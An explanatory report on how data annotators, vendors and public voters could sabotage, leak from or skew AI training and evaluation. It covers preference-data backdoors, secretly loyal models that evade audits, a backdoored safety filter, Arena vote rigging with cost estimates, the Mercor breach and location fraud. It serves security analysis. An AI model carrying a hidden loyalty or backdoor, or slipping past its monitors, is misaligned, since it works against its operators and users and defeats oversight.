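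The two kinds of sabotage depended on each other even more when training used a reward model and reinforcement learning. False comparisons alone had almost no effect, even at 5%. Combined with 2% bad demonstrations, they produced a working backdoor in the larger models but had little effect on the smallest one.

This conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's finding that 5% false comparisons were enough. In their main experiment, they had also put corrupted data into the earlier demonstration stage, but that may not fully explain the difference, because they report that the attack also works when that stage is clean. The two teams used different models and measured success differently, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

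Combined attacks require coordination. When Sanderson's team planted a different cue at each of the two stages, as two unrelated saboteurs would, each cue had its own effect and the later one dominated. Two hostile annotators who don't know about each other therefore wouldn't produce the combined effect by accident. But someone inside a vendor that supplies both demonstrations and comparisons could produce it if they controlled both projects.

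When a program that checks answers replaces human preferences in training, annotators have no preference labels to falsify. Sanderson and colleagues treat this kind of training as resistant to their attack for that reason. However, *Backdoors in RLVR* shows that a small amount of bad data among the training tasks can still plant a backdoor that bypasses a model's safety training. The people who could do this are those who supply tasks and environments.

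### How many annotators an attack would take

A simple division converts these results into a number of people:

people needed = bad examples needed / examples each person supplies

If everyone supplies the same number of labels, an attacker who needs 5% of them must control one annotator in 20. An attacker who needs a fixed number of bad examples might need only one person, depending on how much work each annotator does. Two projects described earlier show the range:

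| Project | Annotators | Items per person | People needed for 5% of the data | People needed for 250 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's InstructGPT comparisons | about 40 | about 800 prompts | 2 | 1 |
| NVIDIA's preference data | about 6,400 | about 19 labels | 320 | 13 |

On a team as small as OpenAI's in 2022, two people working together could have supplied 5% of the data. Placing 320 people on a project like NVIDIA's would be a large operation, so a 5% share there suggests an organised group or a compromised vendor. Someone with access to the vendor's systems could change labels after honest annotators had submitted them. These figures assume that every bad label reaches the training data, but NVIDIA discards outlying labels, which would often prevent this.

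At two hours per task, one person would need more than 12 weeks of full-time work to complete 250 tasks, and other workers would review the results. But the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment needed only 50 to 90 examples, which one person could write in two and a half to four and a half weeks at the same rate.

It isn't clear whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more for preference data. Souly's team tested only attacker-written text and found that the number mattered more. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share matters more for comparisons, but they had little evidence. They ran the final stage twice with 3% false data, so training included more cued prompts in total than a single run at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. This may be because a model learns less from repeated prompts than from new ones.

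The larger the dataset, the more it matters whether an attack depends on the share of false comparisons or their number. With one million comparisons, an attacker who needs a 5% share must supply 50,000 false ones. If the attack depends on the number, the 2,100 that worked for Rando and Tramèr might be enough, at only 0.2% of the data. An experiment that kept the number of false comparisons fixed while adding clean ones would help to settle this.

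The share of labels an untrusted person supplies can also understate the damage they could do. Kusaka and colleagues prove that a set of false labels can have the same effect on a reward model as a much larger set, especially when the dataset is large compared with the number of features the model uses to score answers. The proof assumes the attacker can see the whole dataset, so it describes a worst case. Someone with access to a vendor's systems is more likely to come close to it than an ordinary annotator, who sees only their own tasks.

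None of these experiments compared annotators of different nationalities. The researchers created the bad data themselves, usually with software, and a false label has the same effect on training whoever entered it. To connect the results to a particular country, we would need to know how much more likely its annotators are to attempt sabotage, and whether they could coordinate. These experiments provide no evidence on either.

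### Secret loyalties

The backdoors described so far trigger one fixed kind of misbehaviour. A hostile state might prefer a model that quietly works for it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests when the people who run, audit or use it have not been told. This actor, called the principal, could be a foreign state, a company or one of the AI developer's own executives. The definition covers only loyalties that someone caused on purpose.

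*A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies models that are secretly loyal to a principal by when they act and what they do. A narrow one might insert one particular flaw into computer code whenever it encounters a password, which is close to an ordinary backdoor. A broad one would examine every conversation for a chance to help its principal and use its own judgement about how to do so. This would be much harder to anticipate, because no fixed cue or action would reveal it.

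Kwon and colleagues cite Lamerton and Roger (2026), who gave Qwen models a narrow hidden loyalty by fine-tuning them to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who had realistic resources but could only converse with the models failed to distinguish them from normal ones. Asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. It is not yet known whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty.

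A model can also seem loyal even if nobody has sabotaged it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Under Kwon's definition, such an accident wouldn't count as a secret loyalty, but the behaviour would look much the same to a user.

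None of this work shows that annotators could plant a broad loyalty through their labels. Someone with access to the whole training process has far more power, and Kwon and colleagues recommend strict controls on that access even for executives. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note by the research organisation Forethought, considers an extreme case in which an attacker uses poisoned data to make advanced AI systems help them seize power. Forethought says it has limited confidence in the note.

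The safety filter that monitors a model might be easier to sabotage than the model itself. Kwon's team cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in such a filter, which still worked well enough that ordinary testing would miss the change. Annotators who label data for filters may therefore need as much scrutiny as those who work on the main model.

### The search for real cases

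A brief search found no confirmed case of a state directing annotators to poison a model, but the possibility is real enough for security researchers to plan for. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists recruiting insiders and compromising suppliers among the ways a state could interfere with AI systems, alongside deceiving staff and hacking.

The closest claim comes from the website AI Security Wire, which describes an attack on an annotation company as "confirmed". The attacker reportedly deceived a senior engineer, kept access for about four months and altered an estimated 2% to 3% of the batches the company processed. Three customers are said to have noticed odd behaviour in their models. The account doesn't name the company or its customers, so outsiders can't check it. Even if it is accurate, the attacker needed one employee's mistake and no hostile annotators, so a rule about annotators' nationality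 wouldn't have stopped the attack.

The better-documented cases involve public web pages. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that has tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. A chatbot can cite a page found through a live search, so this doesn't prove that the network changed what any model learned in training. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement outside government that hopes to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless.

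The web is attractive to attackers because they don't need to get a job at a vendor, pass a screening test or guess which company the work is for. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated posting text in the comment sections of web pages to estimate how often it would end up in a model's pretraining data. They estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so getting 250 documents into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting.

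The effect of this kind of poisoning also faded with later training. Graf's team trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, then fine-tuned them on clean instructions. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, and the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%. Commercial models are far larger, and the experiment doesn't show whether the trend continues at their scale.

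The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to poison a model through its annotators. An attacker would design a backdoor to pass ordinary tests, and a failed attempt might look like careless work. A vendor that caught a saboteur would also have a commercial reason to dismiss the person quietly.

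## Annotators and voters in model evaluation

Developers also pay people to evaluate models, and some ask the public to do it. Their judgements influence a model through the developer's decisions about which version to release, which failures to fix, and what to improve next. The judgements themselves normally don't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena's policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows developers to test several variants of an unreleased model on the site and receive the results privately. Arena tells voters in its *FAQ* that their feedback can influence which models go ahead.

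In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place in the ranking. Users then noticed that the released version lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked version to appeal to people. Meta had optimised that version for what honest voters liked, which distorted the ranking without any false votes.

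Evaluation labels can also become training labels. Arena (2026) announced in October that it had trained image models on 5 million of its users' votes, combined with rubric scores. One of the models rose to second place in Arena's ranking, so Arena used votes from the same site both to train the model and to rank it.

### Four kinds of evaluation

People's backgrounds can affect an evaluation in different ways, depending on what they contribute:

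| Evaluation | What people contribute | How their background can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Questions and correct answers | Which countries and subjects the questions cover |
| Human safety rating | A judgement of how harmful an answer is | Where they draw the line on borderline content |
| Public preference vote | A choice between two answers | Their tastes, and who chooses to visit the site |
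| Automated grader with a human rubric | Criteria and their weights | What the criteria reward or leave out |

A test with a fixed answer key gives the same score wherever it is run. Safety ratings depend more on the rater's judgment, although raters' backgrounds had little influence on their disagreements about the DICES chatbot conversations. For the most sensitive tests, export controls can limit who may take part.

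If the person who writes a medical rubric forgets to penalise a dangerous drug combination, an automated grader using that rubric can give full marks to answers that recommend the combination, whichever version of the model it is testing.

Public votes give the organiser the least control over who judges. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) notes that an organiser who selects the raters can control their qualifications, backgrounds and incentives, but the results may reflect ordinary use less well. It cites earlier research in which schoolteachers and crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated computer-written text very differently.

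### An exam that favours American knowledge

MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to law. Its creators compiled it from English-language sources, and developers often translate it by machine to test models in other languages.

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) examined how much the exam depends on local knowledge. They asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject, and identify those that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. At least three people reviewed each question, and a label counted if at least half of them chose it. By this standard, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive.

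Most of these questions were about the West. Of those that needed knowledge of one region, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe. Of those that needed knowledge of one culture, 86.5% were about Western culture, 4% South Asian and 1.1% African. Almost three-quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. The instructions for one subject, Moral Scenarios, specify American moral standards.

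Annotators marked 442 of the 650 humanities questions as culturally sensitive, but only 23 of the 950 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The slant comes from which questions the exam includes, so it can be present even if the answers are correct. Translation doesn't remove it, because translating a question about American law into Hindi doesn't change its subject.

Translation can also add errors. Singh and colleagues hired professional annotators to check machine translations into Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and the annotators edited 38.5% of the questions on average. Many edits may only have made the wording more natural, but finding serious errors requires people who know the language well.

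The researchers then ranked 14 models in each language. When they used only the culturally sensitive questions instead of the whole sample, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, moving 7.3 places in total. When they used only the other questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving 3.7 places in total. Most of the moves were therefore small, though models moved by up to five places in Malagasy.

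Culture may not explain all of this difference. The other questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them should resemble the overall ranking anyway. The ranking based on the sensitive questions is also more affected by chance, because there are only 792 of them. More than half of these are from the humanities, so a model could rise in that ranking because it is good at history or philosophy in general.

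Whether models did better on the sensitive questions or the others depended on which set of questions was used. On the full annotated sample, they did better on the sensitive questions, which Singh's team attributes to the subjects those questions cover. On a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind per language, they did worse on the sensitive ones. To isolate the effect of culture on rankings, researchers would need to compare equal numbers of questions from the same subjects.

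### One safety threshold, two countries

A safety test can give opposite results in two countries even when raters agree about the worst answers. Suppose a developer tests each version of a chatbot on 200 prompts. People rate the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and an answer counts as harmful if its average rating is at least 3. The developer releases a version if no more than 5% of its answers count as harmful.

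In this invented example, raters in country A are half a point stricter than those in country B about jokes that stereotype a religion:

| Type of answer | Average rating in A | Average rating in B | Answers in version 1 | Answers in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 1.2 | 176 | 161 |
| Joke about a religion | 3.2 | 2.7 | 18 | 36 |
| Dangerous instructions | 4.6 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |

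By country B's ratings, 3% of version 1's answers are harmful, so it passes. By country A's, 12% are harmful and it fails.

The ratings also influence what the developer does next. Version 2 produces half as many dangerous instructions but twice as many jokes. A developer who hires raters only in country B sees the share of harmful answers fall to 1.5% and concludes that the model has improved, although by country A's standard the share has risen to 19.5%.

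Hiring equal numbers of raters in both countries and averaging their ratings wouldn't solve the problem. The jokes would average 2.95, just below the threshold, so both versions would pass. The jokes would count as harmful only if at least 60% of the raters came from country A. Reporting each country's result separately would show the disagreement, but the developer would still have to decide which country's standard to apply where.

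Real differences between countries are largest for comments about social groups, so this problem is more likely with jokes about religion than with instructions for making a weapon.

### How many votes it takes to change a ranking

An attacker could try to promote a model on Arena by voting for it repeatedly. Two teams tested this in early 2025 using about 1.7 million past votes, without touching the live ranking. Huang's team estimated how many votes an attacker who could usually recognise the target model's answers would need:

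| Change in the target model's rank | Attacker's votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because the site chooses the models and the target rarely appears. At one minute per prompt, moving a model from second place to first would take one person about 19 weeks of full-time work, and moving one from fifth to first would take more than a year and a half. A serious attempt would therefore need automated accounts or many people.

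*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach that also uses votes on other models. These votes can help the target because the site calculates all the scores together. With 20,000 votes, this method raised models about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on the target. The number of votes is comparable to the number of prompts in the table, because the attacker votes on nearly every prompt.

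The ten-place gain applies to an attacker who always knows which models are competing. In a simulation closer to the real site, with 25 models, the average gain was five places for one version of the method and three for another.

Arena already had protection against bots, limits on how often people could vote and checks for malicious users. While working with Huang's team, it was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from bots. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 without defences and substantially more with them. But they doubt any defence could stop a well-funded attacker who hired many people to vote.

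Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes contradicting the models' past results. Even at the filter's strictest setting, their method gained six or seven places.

When Huang's paper appeared, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. A company or a gambler could profit from doing so. Struct, a website that tracks prediction markets, lists a bet on whether Meta will have the top AI model this year, which Arena's ranking will settle. An attacker with either motive could be in any country. Screening a vendor's annotators by nationality wouldn't help, because Arena's voters don't work for a vendor.

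A few unusual votes can also decide first place without any attack. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements. The researchers chose the most influential votes to remove, so the finding doesn't mean that any two votes could have changed the result, but it does show that the difference between first and second place can be too small to matter.

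### What Arena has changed since

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns in September 2025. In January 2026, it started applying its vote filters more consistently, which barely changed the rankings. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how much undetected votes affect the rankings. Huang's team had already found that attackers could evade one such filter by imitating ordinary voters.

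Since May 2026, the ranking has also included votes from people who came to chat with a single model, after Arena turned a tenth of those chats into contests. Additional honest votes should dilute false ones. However, Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if another model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases in its text ranking.

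Arena also shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, so readers can see when first place is effectively a tie. Developers who put a model on the site before its official release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. This rule addresses the confusion over Llama 4, but developers may still test several private variants and release the one voters like best.

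Some of Arena's newer rankings depend less on votes. One introduced in June 2026 scores models on their behaviour during longer tasks, including how often users have to correct them. For one of its measures, a language model now judges whether each failed command was the tested model's fault, which gives the judge model more influence over the ranking.

It is unclear from these changes how many votes an attack would need today, because both teams ran their simulations before the changes were made and Arena's leaderboard policy doesn't specify whether voters must log in.

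### Evaluation labels compared with training labels

A bad evaluation label is usually easier to undo than a bad training label. Removing the influence of a bad training label can require retraining the model. An evaluation label doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer can discard it and recalculate the result, or ask other people to rate the same answers. In October 2025, for example, Arena tightened its definition of a coding prompt and applied the new rule to past votes.

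But a saboteur may need far fewer false labels to change a test result than to plant a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr needed about 2,100 false comparisons to plant a working backdoor through preference data. In the two-country example, a version with 12 harmful answers out of 200 would fail. If one person rated each answer, an annotator could make that version pass by calling two harmful answers safe. The two attacks achieve different things, since the false ratings only conceal harm the model already does. Having several people rate each answer would make it harder to change the result this way.

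Developers also tend to reuse their tests, so one error, whether accidental or deliberate, can hide the same fault in every version of a model. If a developer's safety panel didn't recognise an Australian slur, as may have happened with two of the panels in Lee's study, each new version could use the word and pass. Repeating the test with the same kind of panel would give the same result, and the developer might learn of the problem only when Australian users complained.

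## What annotators can see and leak, and how location is faked

An annotator who labels everything correctly can still leak a developer's secrets by copying what is on the screen. But each annotator usually sees only a small part of a project, while the vendor's systems may hold all of it. In March 2026 hackers stole data from the American vendor Mercor through infected software, and nobody has shown that an annotator helped them. Location matters too, because local law can compel people to hand over what they have. Vendors can't always tell where their annotators are, because some people rent accounts or disguise their internet connections.

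### What the work exposes

The risk depends on different things for different kinds of material:

| Material | What it could reveal | What the risk mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from unreleased models | What a coming model can do and where it fails | The vendor's systems, since one annotator sees few answers |
| Guidelines and rubrics | What the developer wants to improve, and what it counts as a good answer | The people, since everyone on a project may receive them |
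| Users' conversations and other personal data | Private facts about identifiable people | The person and the place, since even one record can do harm |
| Technical data under export controls | How to make or use sensitive technology | The place, since showing it to someone abroad can itself be illegal |
| Expert datasets | Training material that a rival would otherwise have to pay for | The vendor's systems, which hold the whole set |

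On a project divided like NVIDIA's, each annotator would see only about 0.05% of the items. A contractor on OpenAI's much smaller team in 2022 saw about 2.5% of the prompts. Anyone trying to steal a whole dataset would do far better to break into the vendor's database than to recruit annotators one at a time.

Guidelines are different, because a developer may give the same document to everyone on the project. If each annotator independently has a probability p of leaking it, and there are n annotators, then

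chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is one in 1,000. With 40 annotators, the chance of a leak is about 4%, and with 6,400 it is 99.8%. To get back to 4% with the larger team, the developer would need annotators about 160 times less likely to leak. Choosing them by nationality is unlikely to reduce the risk that much, so a developer who sends guidelines to thousands of people should expect a rival to be able to read them.

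A vendor can also expose guidelines through carelessness. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI, some marked confidential, in online files that anyone with the link could open.

Vendors often know much more than their annotators. At Mercor, annotators work without knowing the client's name, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Hovde points out that vendors who help design a developer's training data can learn which models the developer is building and which skills it is trying to improve. A foreign competitor could therefore seek this information by investing in a vendor, without placing anyone among its annotators.

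Some of this knowledge spreads through ordinary business. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company serves AI laboratories, developers of open models and large corporations with the same experts and methods, and that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other." He presents this as an advantage for customers, but it might also mean that one laboratory's approach helps improve another company's model.

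Training data can also leak from the finished model. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) found in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* that examples contributed by one person can make it easier to extract other people's fine-tuning data.

### The breach at Mercor

The break-in at Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM designed to collect passwords, access keys and other credentials from any system that installed it. Developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The attackers took over a maintainer's login to publish two infected versions, which stayed online for roughly 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked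 Data Breach*.

That was long enough to compromise Mercor. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which the company sent to affected experts in June, reports that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but by its own dates the intruder had access for up to a week.

On 30 March, an extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter writes that the gang allegedly offered the data for $1 million without promising any buyer exclusive use. He compares that price with the more than $1.5 million a day that Mercor pays its contractors. The gang also published samples, which appeared to include internal Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. According to Nolan,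 it was unclear how Lapsus$ had got the data, though security researchers believed that TeamPCP had begun working with the gang.

Mercor confirmed the breach the next day. It was the first victim of TeamPCP's campaign to do so publicly, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), but it did not confirm what Lapsus$ said the data contained. Accounts of the amount of data taken also varied. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reported a claim of only "hundreds of gigabytes", while The Next Web (2026) presented the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's own finding.

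Mercor published the results of its investigation on 25 June. The table compares the main claims with what Mercor (2026) acknowledged:

| Subject | What hackers, plaintiffs or unconfirmed reports claimed | What Mercor acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount | About 4 terabytes | No figure |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes | No public finding |
| Contractors and applicants | A 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Sensitive information affected for "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
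| Customers | Datasets and details of secret AI projects | "Very limited" impact, with details given privately to each customer |
| Mercor's employees | No separate figure | No data affected |

A "very limited subset" of Mercor's five million experts could still be a lot of people. The plaintiff in one lawsuit estimates that the breach affected more than 40,000 people in the United States, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. That unconfirmed figure would be about 0.8% of Mercor's experts.

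The public still doesn't know whether the hackers obtained any rubrics, expert datasets or answers from unreleased models. Mercor attributes the small effect on customers to many of them running annotation projects on their own platforms. If so, storing the work there protected these developers better than any information about the annotators could have.

### How customers and contractors responded

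Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely within days. TechRepublic, citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and that other laboratories reconsidered their arrangements. Meta later said it had ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

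Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with the company over the previous few months. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers.

Contractors had filed at least seven class actions over the Mercor data breach by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). They allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims and calls them speculative. If screenshots were exposed, the monitoring meant to keep contractors honest also created more material for hackers to steal. Screenshots taken during a task may also show the customer's prompts and rubrics.

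The breach has done little visible damage to Mercor's business. In November 2026 the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Its chief executive said it had over 100 customers, more than double the number a year earlier, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). Customers who stayed may have learned privately that they had lost little, or they may have had no better supplier.

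The hackers got into an American vendor through software that companies all over the world use, so a rule against foreign annotators wouldn't have stopped them. It might not have kept the data from a foreign rival either, since Lapsus$ was apparently willing to sell to anyone. Kannegieter expects Chinese AI companies to try to get such data. He bases this on American laboratories' accusations that Chinese ones have trained models on Claude's answers without permission, but he offers no evidence that any Chinese company obtained Mercor's files.

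Collecting training data in-house also carries security risks. In June 2026 a possible security problem led Meta to pause a programme that recorded its employees' keystrokes and screens to train AI models, according to Geo.tv's *Meta suspends controversial worker monitoring program* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data.

### When the law can compel an annotator

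An annotator who would never betray a client can still have to answer to the local authorities. China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, is the example that politicians and security officials cite most often. Several of its articles bear on this risk:

- Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know of it secret.
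- Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask them for this help.
- Article 16 allows officers, with approval, to question people and to read or collect relevant files and objects.
- Article 17 allows officers to requisition communications equipment and premises.
- Article 28 allows the authorities to detain people who obstruct intelligence work for up to 15 days, or to prosecute them if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

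Lawyers disagree about how far these duties go. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei submitted an opinion from a Chinese law firm to the American communications regulator. The firm argued that the law doesn't empower the government to force companies to plant spying tools in their equipment, and that it doesn't apply to their subsidiaries abroad. Supporters of this narrower reading also cite Article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law and protect people's legitimate rights.

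Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the exact wording matters less than whether anyone could refuse. A company that believed an order was unlawful would have little hope of getting a Chinese court to block it, and the government has many other ways to pressure a business. This seems the stronger argument when applied to an annotator, who has far less power than Huawei. But it shows only that the authorities could obtain the material if they wanted it. A brief search found no reported case of them using the law against an annotator.

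The law makes an annotator's location matter separately from their nationality. Chinese officers can seize the laptop of an American who grades chatbot answers in Shanghai, but not that of a Chinese citizen doing the same job in Toronto. However, Article 7 has no explicit exception for citizens abroad, and officials could put pressure on the citizen's relatives in China.

Other governments, including the American government, also compel people to hand over information. But in the US a company can openly fight such a demand in court, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone. The practical risk in any country therefore depends on whether a person or company there can refuse an improper demand and get a fair hearing.

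How much a seizure would reveal depends on how the developer sets up the work. If annotators use a website that shows one task at a time and stores nothing on their computers, officers who take a laptop may find little. They could still make the annotator log in or describe the guidelines from memory.

Developers may also struggle to get redress for an ordinary leak in another country. An annotator who copies a rubric has probably broken a confidentiality agreement, but a Californian court's judgment has no automatic force in Kenya or China. The developer might have to sue again locally, against a person who could never pay for the damage. Even in California, a lawsuit wouldn't make the rubric secret again, so the main benefit of a working court system is that it may deter leaks.

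### How people fake their location

Vendors can respond to these risks by country only if they know which country an annotator is in. There are several ways to mislead them:

- Someone in an accepted country opens an account, passes the checks, then sells or rents it to someone elsewhere. The vendor's records contain a real name and a real background check, but they describe the wrong person.
- An annotator connects through a virtual private network (VPN) or a rented server, so that the vendor sees an internet address in another country.
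- A subcontractor passes tasks on to people whom the vendor has never screened. The developer may know only the address of the company that sends the invoice.
- An applicant uses a stolen or invented identity from the start.

Most people who fake their location probably do it for the wages. A job that pays $50 an hour in one country and is closed to people in another gives those people a strong reason to lie about where they are. A false location is therefore weak evidence that somebody is a spy. But a spy could use the same accounts and software, and would look to the vendor like everyone else who had lied to get work.

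Some of the best evidence of faked locations comes from the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *The Shape of and Solutions to the MTurk Quality Crisis*, analysed 38 studies and found that people were using rented servers to get into studies that should have excluded them. This wasn't new, but it had recently become more common. These participants gave particularly low-quality answers, which could make the effects being studied look weaker.

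This could also distort research on national differences. There is no evidence that any of the American annotators Lee's team recruited there were really in other countries, but if some were, their labels would have blurred the contrast between Americans and everyone else.

### North Korean workers under false names

The North Korean government runs an organised operation using these methods, though the confirmed cases come from general IT work. It sends skilled workers to find remote jobs under false identities and takes much of what they earn. In the best-known case, Christina Chapman ran a "laptop farm" from her home in Arizona. American companies posted computers to her house, believing their employees lived there, and she connected the machines so that people abroad could control them. Anyone checking the internet address would have seen an ordinary American home.

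According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. A court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

Some of these workers have also reached sensitive material. In June 2025 the department described a related case in which an overseas worker accessed the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The files included technical data under arms-export controls. The job was ordinary IT work, but the worker's false location led to the kind of exposure that developers fear from annotation.

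Annotation vendors are plausible targets for the same scheme because they hire remotely and in large numbers, and expert tasks pay well. American agencies warned in 2022 that North Korean workers were using other people's accounts on freelance marketplaces, and OpenAI had found some of its InstructGPT labellers through a marketplace of that kind. But a brief search found no confirmed case of a North Korean worker inside an annotation vendor, and no vendor's count of the accounts it had closed for a false identity or location. It is therefore unclear from outside these companies how common the problem is.

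A vendor that checks identities at the start may not know who is working later, because an annotator can give their account to someone else after the interview. The checks also create records that an impostor could use. If Lapsus$ really took three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents from Mercor, it has much of what someone would need to pose as an approved expert. Mercor said in June that it had no evidence that anyone had used the stolen data fraudulently.

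## Laws and company rules that restrict annotation by country

None of the American rules described here bans AI developers from hiring foreign annotators in general. The closest ones protect particular kinds of data, so whether they apply depends on what data an annotator would see. The only government rules described here that were written specifically for annotators are Chinese, and they regulate training and checking rather than nationality.

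The table sorts the main rules by what they test:

| Rule | What it tests | Status | Does it reach annotators? | Main risk addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence act | Who developed the AI | In force | Only the AI tools they use on Pentagon contracts | All three, but only for certain developers' models |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Who developed the AI | Proposed | No | The same |
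| Justice Department's data rule | Where the recipient lives and works, and for whom | In force | Yes, if they see enough sensitive data about Americans | Access |
| Export controls | Citizenship and location | In force | Yes, if they see controlled technology | Access |
| Security clearances | Citizenship and personal background | In force | Yes, on classified work | Access and sabotage |
| Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act | Security of the supply chain | Enacted, with standards to follow | Possibly | Sabotage and access |
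| General Services Administration's AI clause | Control of the model and handling of government data | In force | Yes, if they handle government data | Access, and to some extent values |
| Chinese annotation standards | Training, competence and separation of duties | In force | Yes | Values and sabotage |
| Vendors' country lists | Where the annotator lives | Vendors can change them at any time | Yes | Vendors seldom say |

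### Bans on particular AI products

President Trump signed the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 in December 2025. Section 1532 of the act gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove from the Pentagon's systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. The ban also covers AI from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds a stake of at least 20%. Contractors may not use this AI to carry out Pentagon contracts, but the section doesn't stop them from using it for other customers.

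AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* is more lenient towards other Chinese AI. The Secretary only has to consider issuing guidance against risky AI from a wider group of companies. This group includes any AI company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, any under those countries' unmitigated influence, and any on two US government lists. Contractors have to stop using such a company's AI only if the Secretary issues the guidance.

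Some summaries don't make this distinction clearly. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the section as prohibiting AI from all four countries. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) counts the wider group's products as "Covered AI", but in the section that term applies only to products of DeepSeek and High Flyer's group.

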